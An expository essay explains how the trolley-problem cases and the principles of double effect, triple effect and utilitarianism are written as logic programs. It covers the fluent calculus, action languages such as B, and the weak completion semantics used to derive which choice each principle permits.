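# Encoding the trolley problem in a logic of action: how a program derives which choice is permissible

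## What are the trolley cases, and what must a logic of action be able to say about them?

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless somebody intervenes, and the intervention will kill one person who was otherwise safe. Most people accept the intervention in some versions and reject it in others, although the number of deaths is the same, and philosophers have argued since 1967 about what explains the difference. Since the late 2000s, artificial intelligence researchers have written the cases as logic programs. Each program describes the scene, lists the available actions and their effects, and states a moral principle as rules. A solver, general software for drawing conclusions from rules, then derives what follows from each choice and which choice the principle permits.

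### The three cases

The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the runaway tram in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), which compares two decisions. In the first, a judge faces rioters who hold five hostages, and he can save the five only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track, where five men are working, onto another, where one man is working. Foot asks why we say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, when the idea of framing the innocent man appals us.

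One possible answer is that the driver does not aim at anyone's death. If the man on the second track found a foothold in the tunnel wall and survived, the driver would not jump down and kill him with a crowbar. The judge needs his victim dead, and if the man proved hard to hang, the judge would have to find another way to kill him. Foot took this answer seriously but came to prefer another, that we have a strict negative duty not to injure people and a weaker positive duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few as possible, whereas the judge would injure one man to help five others.

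The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the problem its name in 1976. Lillehammer's *The Trolley Problem* describes how she replaced Foot's driver first with a passenger and later with a bystander, because neither had set the trolley in motion. Three of her cases have become standard.

In the bystander case, the driver has fainted and the trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A passer-by stands next to a switch that will send the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985) holds that the passer-by may throw the switch. This is awkward for Foot's explanation, because a passer-by who does nothing injures nobody and merely fails to help. The strict duty not to injure the one should therefore outweigh the duty to help the five, making it wrong to throw the switch.

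In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge over the track next to a very heavy man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path. Everyone Thomson asked said that pushing him would be wrong.

The loop case changes the bystander case by making the side track curve round and rejoin the main one. A trolley turned onto it would reach the five from the other direction, except that a heavy man is standing on the loop and his body stops it. Without him, turning the trolley would save nobody. Thomson thought that the extra track could hardly make a major moral difference and concluded that one may turn the trolley here too, though opinion is much more divided than on the bystander case. In her layout, if the five were absent, the trolley would run round the loop the other way and kill the man. Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*,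 therefore stipulates that with nobody on the main track, the trolley would keep going straight and hurt no one. A programmer encoding the case has to decide whether to include this stipulation.

Programmers also simplify the cases. *The Weak Completion Semantics and Equality* (Dietz Saldanha, Hölldobler and colleagues, 2018) puts two people on the main track instead of five, and in its loop case the collision slows the trolley long enough for the two to escape. These changes don't affect the structure of the choice.

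Thomson also proposed a test for whether an agent uses the one person to save the five. The agent does so if they could not have saved the five had that person gone out of existence just before the agent acted. In the bystander case, the agent could still have saved them, because an empty side track works just as well. On the footbridge and in the loop, the agent could not. Since Thomson thought that turning the trolley in the loop was permissible, she concluded that "using a person" could not be the whole explanation. She proposed that an agent may redirect an existing threat from more people to fewer, so long as the means of redirecting it do not themselves violate a right of the victim. Shoving a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he lands unhurt, while turning a trolley violates nobody's. In 2008 she changed her mind and argued that the bystander should not throw the switch.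 Her vanishing test has lasted better among programmers, because a program can run the scene with the one person removed.

### Three principles and their verdicts

The simplest rule to state is the utilitarian one, which is to choose the action with the best overall outcome. In these cases, that means the fewest deaths, however they come about. The rule therefore favours intervening in every case, on the footbridge as well as at the switch.

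The doctrine of double effect starts from the observation that one act may have two effects, a good one that the agent aims at and a bad one that the agent only foresees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if the killing is not what he intends and the force is not out of proportion. The theologian Joseph Mangan gave a version in 1949 that many writers still use. A person may perform an action with a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

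1. The action in itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the agent produces the good one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for allowing the bad effect.

Throwing the switch in the bystander case meets the conditions. Moving a switch is indifferent in itself, the five survive because the trolley leaves their track, and the one person's death contributes nothing to their survival. Pushing the man off the footbridge fails the second and third conditions because his body stops the trolley. Whether it also fails the first is debatable. *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2015) treats the push itself as indifferent, unlike stealing or lying, but Thomson, as we saw, thought that a shove was already a wrong.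 The loop case fails the third condition for the same reason as the footbridge case.

These verdicts depend on how finely we divide what happens into separate events. On the footbridge, the agent needs the trolley to hit the man. His death is, strictly speaking, a further event, so the agent might claim that it was only a side effect. Foot ridiculed this move with a story about cavers trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit. They blow him up with dynamite and explain that they did not want to kill him, only to blow him into small pieces. She thought defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject the excuse but would have considerable difficulty saying where to draw the line. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and they have not settled it. Anyone who encodes the footbridge case settles it by stipulation, writing "hit by the trolley" and "dead" as one effect or as two.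 Some absolutists, including Elizabeth Anscombe, read the doctrine more strictly and denied that it permits even the bystander to turn the trolley.

The American philosopher Frances Kamm developed the doctrine of triple effect to justify turning the trolley in the loop case, although Otsuka notes that Thomas Hurka suggested the name and that Kamm herself has reservations about the principle. She distinguishes acting *in order that* something will happen from acting *because* it will happen. In her example, I want to give a party for fun, but I would not do so if I had to clean up alone. I foresee that my guests will feel indebted and help. I therefore give the party because they will feel indebted, but not in order to make them feel that way.

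Kamm reads the loop in the same way. Turning the trolley removes the first threat, which comes at the five from the front, but creates a second threat from behind, which the man on the loop happens to block. The agent turns the trolley because it will hit him, not in order to make it hit him. Kamm's evidence is that the agent need not be willing to do anything extra to ensure the collision, such as giving the trolley a further push if it were about to jump over him. This distinction is not available on the footbridge, because the push achieves nothing except through the collision.

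Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, doubts that the distinction fits. A trolley from behind is as lethal as one from the front, so it is hard to believe that the agent aims to protect the five only from the front. It is more natural to say that the agent aims to stop the trolley from hitting them, and that the man's body is a means to that. The agent's unwillingness to do anything extra doesn't prove much about intention either. Suppose my mortal enemy asks me to pass a tray of nuts, and I notice that he doesn't know they will kill him. If I pass the tray because the nuts will kill him, I intend his death, even if I would do nothing further if he declined them. These objections seem strong to me, and they matter for the programs because a program that implements triple effect inherits any flaws in it.

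Dietz Saldanha and colleagues give the following verdicts, which have become the target for encodings of the three cases.

| Principle | Bystander | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect | may turn the trolley | may not | may not push |
| Triple effect | may turn the trolley | may turn the trolley | may not push |
| Utilitarian rule | turn the trolley | turn the trolley | push |

A program needs only the final number of deaths for the bottom row, but it needs more for the top row. In the bystander and loop cases, the agent makes the same movement and the same numbers of people die and live, yet double effect permits the first and forbids the second. A logic that recorded only actions and outcomes could not distinguish the two cases. The logic must also represent the steps between action and outcome, and make it possible to work out what would have happened if the side track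 had been empty.

### Actions, effects and what stays the same

Researchers in artificial intelligence worked on how to represent such steps long before anyone applied that work to trolleys. A simple example for introducing the vocabulary is a room with a lamp, a door, and a person standing at a wall switch.

A *fluent* is a fact about the scene that can change over time, such as the switch being up or the lamp being lit. A *state* is the collection of fluents that hold at one moment. At the start, the door is open and the person is at the switch, while the switch is down and the lamp is dark. Flipping the switch up is an action. Its *preconditions* are that the person is at the switch and that the switch is down. Its *direct effect*, the change included in the action's definition, is that the switch is up.

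Flipping the switch also lights the lamp, through the wiring. The lighting of the lamp is a *ramification*, an indirect effect of the action. It is better to state the wiring once and derive its consequences than to write "the lamp is lit" into the definition of flipping the switch. Otherwise we would have to write it again for every other way of moving the switch, and correct every copy if somebody rewired the room. Ramifications can also form chains. If a light sensor starts a radio whenever the lamp is lit, then flipping the switch starts the radio. The *ramification problem* is to find a general way to derive all such effects without listing them under each action.

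The door was open before the switch was flipped and is still open afterwards. This is obvious to us, but it does not follow from anything we have written down. In ordinary logic, the statement that flipping the switch puts it up is consistent with the door closing at the same instant. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the difficulty of saying what an action does not change as the *frame problem*. The crude remedy is to add a separate statement for each action and each fluent it does not change. With ten actions and a hundred fluents, two of which change per action, that makes 980 statements. The usual remedy is a single rule of inertia, under which a fluent continues to hold unless something ends it.

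Simple solutions to the two problems conflict. The definition of flipping the switch does not mention the lamp, so a rule of inertia that allowed only for direct effects would keep the lamp dark. A workable logic must assume that things stay the same unless an action changes them, directly or indirectly.

The only direct effect of the bystander's action is a change in the switch's position. The trolley's turn onto the side track and the death of the man there are ramifications. The five survive by inertia, since they are already alive and nothing that happens kills them. The distinction between direct effects and ramifications does not match the one between intended harms and side effects. In the loop case, the man's death is also a ramification of moving a switch, but the collision with him saves the five.

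Logicians have built several notations for this kind of reasoning, and Dietz Saldanha and colleagues name three as candidates for the trolley cases. The *situation calculus* labels each fluent with the situation in which it holds, and identifies that situation by the actions taken so far. The *event calculus*, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, uses a timeline on which events start and stop fluents. A fluent that has started holds until an event stops it. The *fluent calculus* writes the whole state as a single expression. An action removes some fluents from the expression and adds others, and the rest remain. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues chose the fluent calculus because it treats fluents as resources that actions use up and produce. Berreby and colleagues had used a version of the event calculus three years earlier.

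### Logic programs and rules with exceptions

A *logic program* is a set of if-then rules. The conclusion, or head, stands on the left of an arrow and the conditions, or body, on the right; a rule without conditions is a plain fact. Two lines are enough for the lamp:

```
lit ← up, not broken
up
```

A program contains the rule that a lamp is lit if its switch is up and its bulb is not broken, along with the fact `up`. A solver cannot derive `broken` from this program, so it concludes `lit`. If the fact `broken` is added, the solver no longer derives `lit`, even though the rule is unchanged.

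In classical logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when we add more, a property called monotonicity. A logic in which new information can remove old conclusions is *non-monotonic*. The standard example, which Berreby and colleagues repeat, is a bird that we assume can fly until we learn that it is a penguin. One could write the exceptions into a classical rule one by one, but then the solver would have to prove that the bird is not a penguin, not an ostrich and not injured before concluding that it can fly. Logic programs differ in how they treat a condition about which they contain no information. Many count it as false, but the program by Dietz Saldanha and colleagues leaves it unknown unless a rule makes it true or false. That program marks possible exceptions with an abnormality predicate, which counts as false until a fact makes it true.

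Moral rules tend to have the same form as the rule about birds. Theft is wrong, but Berreby and colleagues observe that we may revise that judgement when we learn about the thief's alternatives, the indirect consequences or extenuating circumstances. They see double effect as non-monotonic in this sense, because it forbids harmful actions by default but makes an exception for those that meet its four conditions. In Dietz Saldanha and colleagues' program, the action that kills fewer people is preferable by default, but this preference is cancelled if the action involves an intentional direct killing. Both approaches let a modeller add a morally relevant fact without changing the rule, but which facts are morally relevant remains a philosophical question.

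### Two senses of "action language"

Strictly, *action language* names a particular family of formal languages. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz introduced A in 1993 and surveyed A, B and C in 1998. Enrico Giunchiglia and Lifschitz created C. Statements in these languages read almost like English. In A one can write that flipping *causes* the switch to be up *if* it is down. B adds static laws, such as that the lamp is lit *if* the switch is up, which let it represent the indirect effects of actions, called ramifications. Inertia is built into A and B, while in C the modeller states which fluents are inertial. A description in any of the three defines a transition system, a diagram with a node for every possible state and an arrow, labelled with an action, for every possible step between states. Software can then translate the description into a logic program and run a solver on it.

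In the broad sense, an action language is any formal notation for stating the preconditions and effects of actions, which includes the situation, event and fluent calculi. Berreby and colleagues use the term this way when they call their event calculus a "high-level action language". Their program and the one by Dietz Saldanha and colleagues are both written directly as logic programs, without first being written in the action languages A, B or C, so they use an action language only in the broad sense.

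### Why machine ethics took up the cases

Machine ethics studies how to make artificial agents take moral considerations into account. Berreby and colleagues give two reasons for using logic to do this. Machines need some way of handling moral restrictions as people delegate more tasks to them, and writing in a programming language forces the theorist to spell out assumptions that prose can leave vague. The trolley cases suit both purposes because they involve few actions and fixed outcomes, and philosophers have already debated them in detail. They are a less certain guide to actual machines. Königs (2022), in *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, grants that crashes involving self-driving cars resemble trolley dilemmas "at least superficially", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the bystander has no special duties to anyone on the tracks, while a car may well have duties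 to its passengers that it does not have to pedestrians. The Dresden group came to the subject more or less by chance. Steffen Hölldobler recalls in *The Weak Completion Semantics* (2019) that in 2017 Luís Moniz Pereira gave him a new book on programming machine ethics, written with Ari Saptawijaya. Hölldobler's group offered a reading class on the book and asked the students to implement its ethical problems in the fluent calculus. One student, Dominic Deckert, made this his project, but the group first had to extend its existing theory to handle the equations on which the fluent calculus relies.

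## How is a trolley case written down as fluents, actions and ramifications?

In the bystander program of Dietz Saldanha and colleagues, a man named Hank stands next to the switch, with two people on the main track and one on the side track. The program describes this scene, specifies what the trolley can do, and links each of Hank's options to its consequences through a predicate called `causes`.

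### The scene as a multiset

The authors divide the track into three segments. The trolley starts on segment 0, before the switch. Segment 1 is the main track beyond the switch and segment 2 is the side track. Nine fluents are enough for the whole case:

| Fluent | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `t0`, `t1`, `t2` | the trolley is on segment 0, 1 or 2 |
| `c0` | segment 0 is clear of people |
| `m`, `s` | the switch points to the main track or to the side track |
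| `h1`, `h2` | a living person is on segment 1 or 2 |
| `d` | a dead person |

As Thielscher (1994) explains in *Representing Actions in Equational Logic Programming*, this kind of program has no negated fluents, so a fluent that can be false needs a second fluent to stand for its opposite. Here `s` stands for "not `m`". Thielscher adds clauses that detect a state containing both a fluent and its opposite. Hank's program has no such clauses, so the modeller has to avoid writing an action that produces `m` and `s` together.

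An operator `∘` joins the fluents that hold into one expression. At the start this is `t0 ∘ c0 ∘ m ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2`. Three equations govern the operator:

```
(X ∘ Y) ∘ Z = X ∘ (Y ∘ Z)
X ∘ Y = Y ∘ X
X ∘ 1 = X
```

The first two equations make the operator associative and commutative, so brackets and order don't matter. The third makes the constant `1` stand for an empty collection. The result is a *multiset*, which differs from a set in that it can contain several copies of the same element. Two people on the main track are written as two copies of `h1`.

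The encoding omits a fourth equation, X ∘ X = X, because it would turn the multiset into an ordinary set, which doesn't count repeated items. *Equational Logic Programming, Actions, and Change* (Große, Hölldobler and colleagues, 1992) gives the example of Bert, who wants a 75-cent lemonade from a machine that takes only quarters. He has one quarter and a dollar note, which a cashier will change into four quarters. If X ∘ X equalled X, one quarter would be the same as three, and Bert could buy the lemonade without going to the cashier. In a trolley case, two deaths would be the same as one, so the program could not apply a principle that compares numbers of deaths.

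Multisets also reduce the number of possible states. With two lemonades, four dollars and four quarters, Große and colleagues count 1,024 situations if every item is an individual, but only 75 if we just record how many there are of each. However, we then no longer know which quarter Bert has left after spending three. Similarly, Hank's program cannot express which of the two people on the main track dies first. If one of them were Hank's brother, the modeller would need another fluent. Losing this information is harmless if the moral principle depends only on the number of deaths, but it would matter if the principle also depended on special relationships.

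The authors keep casualties apart from everything else, so a complete state is a pair:

```
(t0 ∘ c0 ∘ m ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2, 1)
```

The `1` in the second place means that nobody has died yet. Because the two halves are separate, a rule for comparing Hank's options can use the casualties and ignore the position of the trolley and the switch. Deckert, Dietz Saldanha and colleagues (2019), in *Human Reasoning, Computational Logic, and Ethical Decision Making*, call the two halves ethically irrelevant and ethically relevant fluents. The labels are a little odd, since the living people are in the irrelevant half, but they show where a moral assumption enters the description of the scene, before anyone has stated a moral principle. A modeller who thought that injuries mattered too would have to add a fluent for them to the second half.

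### What the trolley can do

Four clauses describe the trolley's behaviour. Each is a fact about a predicate called `action`, whose arguments are what the action needs from the two halves of the state, the action's name, and what it puts back into the two halves. With an arrow from what the action needs to what it puts back, the four clauses are:

```
downhill:  (t0 ∘ c0 ∘ m, 1)  →  (t1 ∘ c0 ∘ m, 1)
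downhill:  (t0 ∘ c0 ∘ s, 1)  →  (t2 ∘ c0 ∘ s, 1)
kill:      (t1 ∘ h1, 1)      →  (t1, d)
kill:      (t2 ∘ h2, 1)      →  (t2, d)
```

In words:

- If the trolley is on segment 0, the segment is clear and the switch points to the main track, the trolley runs downhill onto segment 1. Segment 0 stays clear and the switch stays where it is.
- If the switch points to the side track instead, the trolley runs onto segment 2.
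- If the trolley is on segment 1 with a living person, it kills that person. The trolley remains on the segment, one `h1` disappears from the first half of the state, and one `d` appears in the second.
- The same happens on segment 2 to a person there.

To carry out an action, the solver removes the action's preconditions C from the old state S and adds its effects E. Thielscher writes the new state as (S − C) ∪ E, where subtraction and union respect the number of copies of each fluent. Fluents that the clause does not mention stay in the state, so the program needs no separate statements about what stays the same. This is how the fluent calculus deals with the frame problem.

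`c0` and `m` appear on both sides of the first clause because the trolley's run consumes them and produces them again. If the modeller forgot to put `m` back, the switch would have no position once the trolley had passed. By design, each `kill` removes one living person, so after two killings on the main track there is no `h1` left and the clause no longer applies. The chain of events then ends without an extra rule that nobody can die twice.

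The `1` among the preconditions requires nothing. Any collection of casualties X equals 1 ∘ X, so `kill` applies whether or not anyone has already died.

Dietz Saldanha and colleagues treat the killing as a separate action, though they could have written the death into the trolley's movement. In the 1994 version of the calculus, one action may have several descriptions, and the solver uses the most specific one that fits the state. For example, shooting a loaded gun unloads it, and a more specific description adds that if a turkey is alive in front of the gun, the turkey dies. `downhill` could likewise have a special clause for an occupied side track. Using a separate action avoids having to rank clauses. It also creates a moment between the trolley's arrival and the death, which matters when we compare their program with other notations.

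### From Hank's choice to its consequences

Hank can change the switch or do nothing. Each option has one starting fact:

```
causes(change,    t0 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2, 1)
causes(donothing, t0 ∘ c0 ∘ m ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2, 1)
```

The first argument of `causes` is Hank's choice, and the other two are the halves of a state it leads to. The two facts differ only in the position of the switch, which is the only thing Hank changes directly. Deckert and colleagues express this with an action clause for `change`, which consumes `m` and produces `s`, and one for `donothing`, which has no preconditions or effects. The bystander program omits these clauses. Instead, the modeller works out by hand what the scene looks like just after Hank has acted and enters the result in the `causes` facts. Whatever these facts contain therefore counts as Hank's own doing, and everything later counts as its consequence.

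A single recursive clause supplies the consequences:

```
causes(A, new1 ∘ rest1, new2 ∘ rest2) ←
    causes(A, old1 ∘ rest1, old2 ∘ rest2),
    A': (old1, old2) → (new1, new2),
    not ab(A')
```

Suppose Hank's choice A leads to a state containing the preconditions `old1` and `old2` of a trolley action A', and A' is not abnormal. Then A also leads to the state in which the effects `new1` and `new2` replace those preconditions. The variables `rest1` and `rest2` stand for the rest of the state, which does not change. The condition on `ab` allows exceptions such as a broken switch.

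If Hank changes the switch, the clause applies twice:

| Trolley action | Consumes | Leaves alone | Produces | Casualties afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `downhill` | `t0 ∘ c0 ∘ s` | `h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2` | `t2 ∘ c0 ∘ s` | none |
| `kill` | `t2 ∘ h2` | `c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1` | `t2` and one `d` | `d` |

After the first step, the trolley is on segment 2 and everybody is still alive. The second and last step yields the fact `causes(change, t2 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1, d)`.

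In the second step, `t2` and `h2` are not adjacent in the expression, but the solver may rearrange it because order is irrelevant. The fluents for the two people on the main track stay unchanged both times, which is the only way the program represents their survival.

The first argument is `change` throughout because the recursive clause copies A from its condition to its conclusion, and only A' varies. Hank makes one choice and the trolley causes the rest, so the program attributes the whole chain to his choice. The paper calls each step a ramification, citing Thielscher's *Controlling Semi-Automatic Systems with FLUX* (2003) for the term. That work extends a programming method for reasoning agents to systems that go on changing by themselves. Its test case is a steam boiler, a much more complex system of the same kind as Hank's trolley. Turning off one pump may make another switch to high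 capacity, which may open a valve, and the chain continues until the boiler reaches a state that produces no further effects.

In this simple encoding, the deaths of the two people on the main track follow from `donothing` in exactly the way that the death on the side track follows from `change`. The predicate `causes` therefore cannot express Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to help them, and a modeller who accepts that distinction would have to add a separate rule about `donothing`.

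The facts also don't include times. All the states in a chain are true of Hank's choice together, including those in which the trolley has not yet hit anybody, and the program doesn't mark which state is last. So anyone who writes a rule for comparing outcomes has to make sure it compares final states.

### Why `causes` no longer takes a plan

When Hölldobler and Schneeberger introduced the fluent calculus in 1990, its purpose was planning. The predicate had a starting state, a sequence of actions and a resulting state as its arguments. Its base case was

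```
causes(X, [ ], X)
```

which means that the empty plan turns any state into itself. Bert's problem is typical of how people used it. We ask for a plan that leads from a dollar and a quarter to a lemonade, and the solver answers that he should get change first and then buy the drink. Because the solver starts from the question, it only has to deal with the states it comes across on the way.

The weak completion semantics works in the opposite direction, starting from the program's facts and deriving everything that follows from them. For this procedure, the base case `causes(X, [ ], X)` stands for a separate fact for every possible multiset, and there are infinitely many multisets because one can always add another copy of a fluent. Deckert and colleagues add that lists and similar recursive structures generally cause the procedure to lose continuity, a mathematical property that its step-by-step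 computation relies on. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues also object to this base case on psychological grounds, because they offer the semantics as a theory of human reasoning and nobody facing Hank's decision starts by considering every possible state of the world. They instead write one base case for each of the agent's options and use the trolley's actions in place of the steps of a plan.

This seems a sensible repair for trolley cases, but it greatly limits what Hank can do. He acts once, at the beginning, so he cannot turn the switch and then turn it back, or shout a warning first, unless the modeller names the whole sequence as a single action and works out its result. Adding the clause for `change` to the trolley's four clauses would not help. If the program also marked `change` as not abnormal, the recursive clause could apply it to the state that follows from `donothing`, and throwing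 the switch would become a consequence of choosing to do nothing.

The new predicate also no longer includes the starting state. To derive what would have happened with an empty side track, another starting fact is added for `change`, with `c2` (segment 2 is clear) in place of `h2`. Only the fluents then show whether a derived state belongs to the actual scene or the imagined one.

### The same scene in language B

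Where actions have only direct effects, the choice of notation matters little. Thielscher proved in 1994 that the calculus can encode any description in the action language A so that exactly the same conclusions follow. The notations begin to differ with ramifications. Here is the side-track half of Hank's scene in the style of B:

```
change causes side
downhill causes on2 if on0 ∧ side
downhill causes ¬on0 if on0 ∧ side
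executable change if ¬side
executable downhill if on0
dead if on2 ∧ man2
```

The three lines with `causes` are *dynamic laws*, which give the direct effects of an action. The two lines with `executable` are *executability conditions*, which give the preconditions. The last line is a *static law*, which mentions no action and holds in every state. If the trolley is on segment 2 and the man is there, he is dead. Gelfond and Lifschitz's *Action Languages* defines B without executability conditions, but later presentations such as the survey *Answer Set Planning* (2022) include them. In C one would write `nonexecutable change if side`, which is shorthand for a law that makes changing the switch in that state produce a contradiction.

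Fluents in B are either true or false, so there are no copies to count. The two people on the main track would each need one fluent, plus another for their death. Actions in B also do not consume their preconditions. After the accident, `man2` is still true because the man's body is still on the track.

Gelfond and Lifschitz define the possible results of an action in B by an equation. A state s′ can follow from a state s through an action a if

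s′ = Cn( E(a, s) ∪ (s ∩ s′) )

E(a, s) contains the direct effects of the action. The intersection s ∩ s′ contains the facts that are true both before and after the action, which is how the equation represents inertia. Cn adds everything the static laws imply. Because s′ appears on both sides, the equation can be used to check a proposed result but doesn't give a method for finding one.

Suppose Hank has changed the switch, so that s consists of `on0`, `¬on2`, `side`, `man2` and `¬dead`. The direct effects of `downhill` are `on2` and `¬on0`. If the proposed result is that the trolley is on segment 2 and the man is dead, it shares `side` and `man2` with s. Adding the direct effects and applying the static law gives `dead`, so we get the proposed state back and it passes. If we propose instead that the man survives, `¬dead` is also among the shared facts, but the static law still adds `dead`.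 The right-hand side then contains a contradiction, so the proposal fails.

A static law works only from its conditions to its conclusion. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, shows why with a lamp that is lit exactly when two switches are closed. If the second switch is closed and we close the first, we expect the lamp to light up. But logically, the connection between switches and lamp would also hold if the lamp stayed dark and the second switch jumped open. The corresponding mistake on the tracks would be to infer from the fact that the man on segment 2 is alive that the trolley cannot get there.

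Rules that have a direction can still allow circular explanations. In *Action Language BC+* (2015, later extended), Babb and Lee consider two switches that must always be in opposite positions, so that flipping one also moves the other. In C+, a successor of C, a description of this device allows both switches to swap positions when nobody touches either, because each movement explains the other. BC+ excludes this circular explanation. It would also suit the trolley cases because the trolley's location can be a single fluent with the values 0, 1 and 2, so the trolley cannot be in two places at once, and because rules can count, which restores some of what B loses by lacking multisets. Babb and Lee's *CPLUS2ASP* (2013) presents a system that translates C+, B and a related language into logic programs that standard solvers can run, and they later adapted it to BC+.

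### A death as a law or as an event

The static law and the `kill` clause both make the man's death an indirect effect of changing the switch, but they describe different courses of events. The static law holds within each state, so it rules out the one combination of `on2`, `man2` and `dead`, out of eight, in which the trolley has reached the man and he is alive. In the fluent calculus program, that combination occurs after `downhill` and before `kill`, as the state `t2 ∘ c0 ∘ s ∘ h1 ∘ h1 ∘ h2` with no casualties.

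B can also represent the intermediate state if we replace the static law with the dynamic law `hit causes dead if on2 ∧ man2` and make `hit` executable when the trolley and the man are on the same segment. But the collision then doesn't have to happen, because a description in B only defines which steps are possible and also allows histories in which `hit` never occurs. In the program by Dietz Saldanha and colleagues, by contrast, the recursive clause yields the result of every trolley action whose preconditions hold, unless an abnormality blocks it.

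Thielscher's informal guideline for choosing between the two treatments is that a single step should cover everything that happens until somebody, such as the agent, has a chance to intervene. A lamp therefore lights in the same step in which its switch is flipped. The trolley's journey to the side track needs its own step, because Hank could still turn the switch back while the trolley is on its way. Nobody can intervene between the impact and the death, so by this guideline the death is better handled by the static law, without a separate `kill` step.

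There is still a case for the finer step in a moral model. A modeller who learns that the man will survive the impact can block `kill` and leave `downhill` as it is, whereas the static law allows no exceptions and would need rewriting. The finer step also lets the model represent the problem of closeness. Under a static law like the one above, the man is dead in every state where the trolley has reached him, so an agent on the footbridge could not even claim to need the collision but not the death.

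## How does the program work out what each choice leads to?

The clauses for Hank's scene each describe a single step. To work out the number of deaths from them, we need a procedure that applies the clauses repeatedly and a way to handle statements about which the program has no information. The weak completion semantics provides both. A *semantics* here is a way of reading a logic program that determines what follows from it. This one differs from others in how it treats missing information.

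### Three truth values

An *atom* is a statement without logical parts, such as `broken` or `ab(kill)`. An *interpretation* consists of a list of true atoms and a list of false atoms, and any atom on neither list is unknown. In the empty interpretation, both lists are empty.

The rules for combining the three values come from the Polish philosopher Jan Łukasiewicz, who published them in 1920. Let 1 stand for true, ½ for unknown and 0 for false. Then "not x" has the value 1 − x, "x and y" has the smaller of the two values, and "x or y" has the larger. Deckert and colleagues give a formula for a rule whose body has the value x and whose head has the value y:

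min(1, 1 − x + y)

This gives the following table:

| | Body true | Body unknown | Body false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Head true** | true | true | true |
| **Head unknown** | unknown | true | true |
| **Head false** | false | unknown | true |

A rule is true exactly when its head is at least as true as its body. An equivalence, written ↔, is true exactly when both sides have the same value.

Three-valued logics differ on the middle cell of the table, where a rule's head and body are both unknown. Stephen Kleene's logic of 1952 makes the rule unknown, whereas Łukasiewicz's makes it true. In classical logic, "A if B" means the same as "A or not B", but Pereira, Dietz and Hölldobler (2014) note in *Contextual Abductive Reasoning with Side-Effects* that the two are not equivalent in Łukasiewicz's logic. If A and B are both unknown, "A or not B" is unknown, while "A if B" is true.

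### From rules to definitions

A rule on its own gives only a sufficient condition. The rule that a lamp is lit if its switch is up and its bulb is not broken leaves open whether the lamp is lit when the switch is down. In 1978, Keith Clark proposed to read the rules of a program as complete definitions, which takes three steps:

1. Merge all rules with the same head into one, joining their bodies with "or".
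2. For every atom that heads no rule, add that it is false.
3. Replace each ← with ↔.

The result is the *completion* of the program. The *weak completion* leaves out step 2, so an atom that heads no rule stays unknown.

Hölldobler and Kencana Ramli (2009), in *Logic Programs under Three-Valued Łukasiewicz Semantics*, illustrate the difference with an agent that is driving a car towards a junction:

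```
cross   ← green, not unusual
unusual ← ambulance
green   ← ⊤
```

The symbol ⊤ stands for truth, so the last line is a fact. No rule has `ambulance` as its head, so Clark's completion makes `ambulance` false. This makes `unusual` false as well, and the car drives into the junction. But the agent may lack information about an ambulance only because its camera is blurred. Under the weak completion, `ambulance`, `unusual` and `cross` are all unknown, and the agent has to check before it crosses. If it finds no ambulance, it can add the line `ambulance ← ⊥`, where ⊥ stands for falsehood. Such a line is called a *negative assumption*.

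A negative assumption such as `ambulance ← ⊥` makes its atom false only under the completion, which turns the rule into `ambulance ↔ ⊥`. As an ordinary rule, it is true whatever the value of `ambulance`, because every rule with a false body is true.

### Licences for inference

Negative assumptions and abnormality predicates come from the cognitive scientist Keith Stenning and the logician Michiel van Lambalgen, who set out their approach in *Semantic Interpretation as Computation in Nonmonotonic Logic* (2005) and later in a book. They treat an everyday conditional, "If A, then B", as a licence to infer B from A provided that nothing abnormal is going on.

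They wanted to explain the *suppression task*, a set of experiments that the psychologist Ruth Byrne published in 1989. *The Weak Completion Semantics* reports the figures. One group learned that a woman has an essay to write, and that if she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library. Of this group, 96% concluded that she would study late. Another group also read that if the library is open, she will study late in the library. Only 38% of them drew the conclusion, though in classical logic it follows just as before. The core of the program for the second group is:

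```
essay ← ⊤
study ← essay, not ab1
ab1   ← ⊥
ab1   ← not open
```

The extra conditional reminds people of a possible exception, namely that the library might be closed. Since the program contains no information about `open`, that atom is unknown, and so are `ab1` and `study`.

A second pair of experiments supports leaving out Clark's step 2. When participants learned that the woman has no essay to write, 46% concluded that she would not study late. The figure fell to 4% when they also read that if she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library. Dietz Saldanha and Fandinno (2019), in *On the Relation between Weak Completion Semantics and Answer Set Semantics*, explain that the atom for the textbook is not the head of any rule, so the weak completion leaves both the textbook and her studying unknown. Clark's completion would make the textbook false, which would imply that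 she will not study late, and hardly any participants concluded that. The weak completion fits the answers less well when the textbook is not mentioned, because it also implies that she will not study late, but fewer than half the participants agreed.

In the trolley program, the condition `not ab(A')` in the recursive clause makes each of the trolley's actions a licence of this kind. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues know of nothing abnormal about either action, so they add two assumptions:

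```
ab(downhill) ← ⊥
ab(kill)     ← ⊥
```

These lines are not optional. Without the second one, `ab(kill)` would be unknown, and the program could not conclude that anybody dies.

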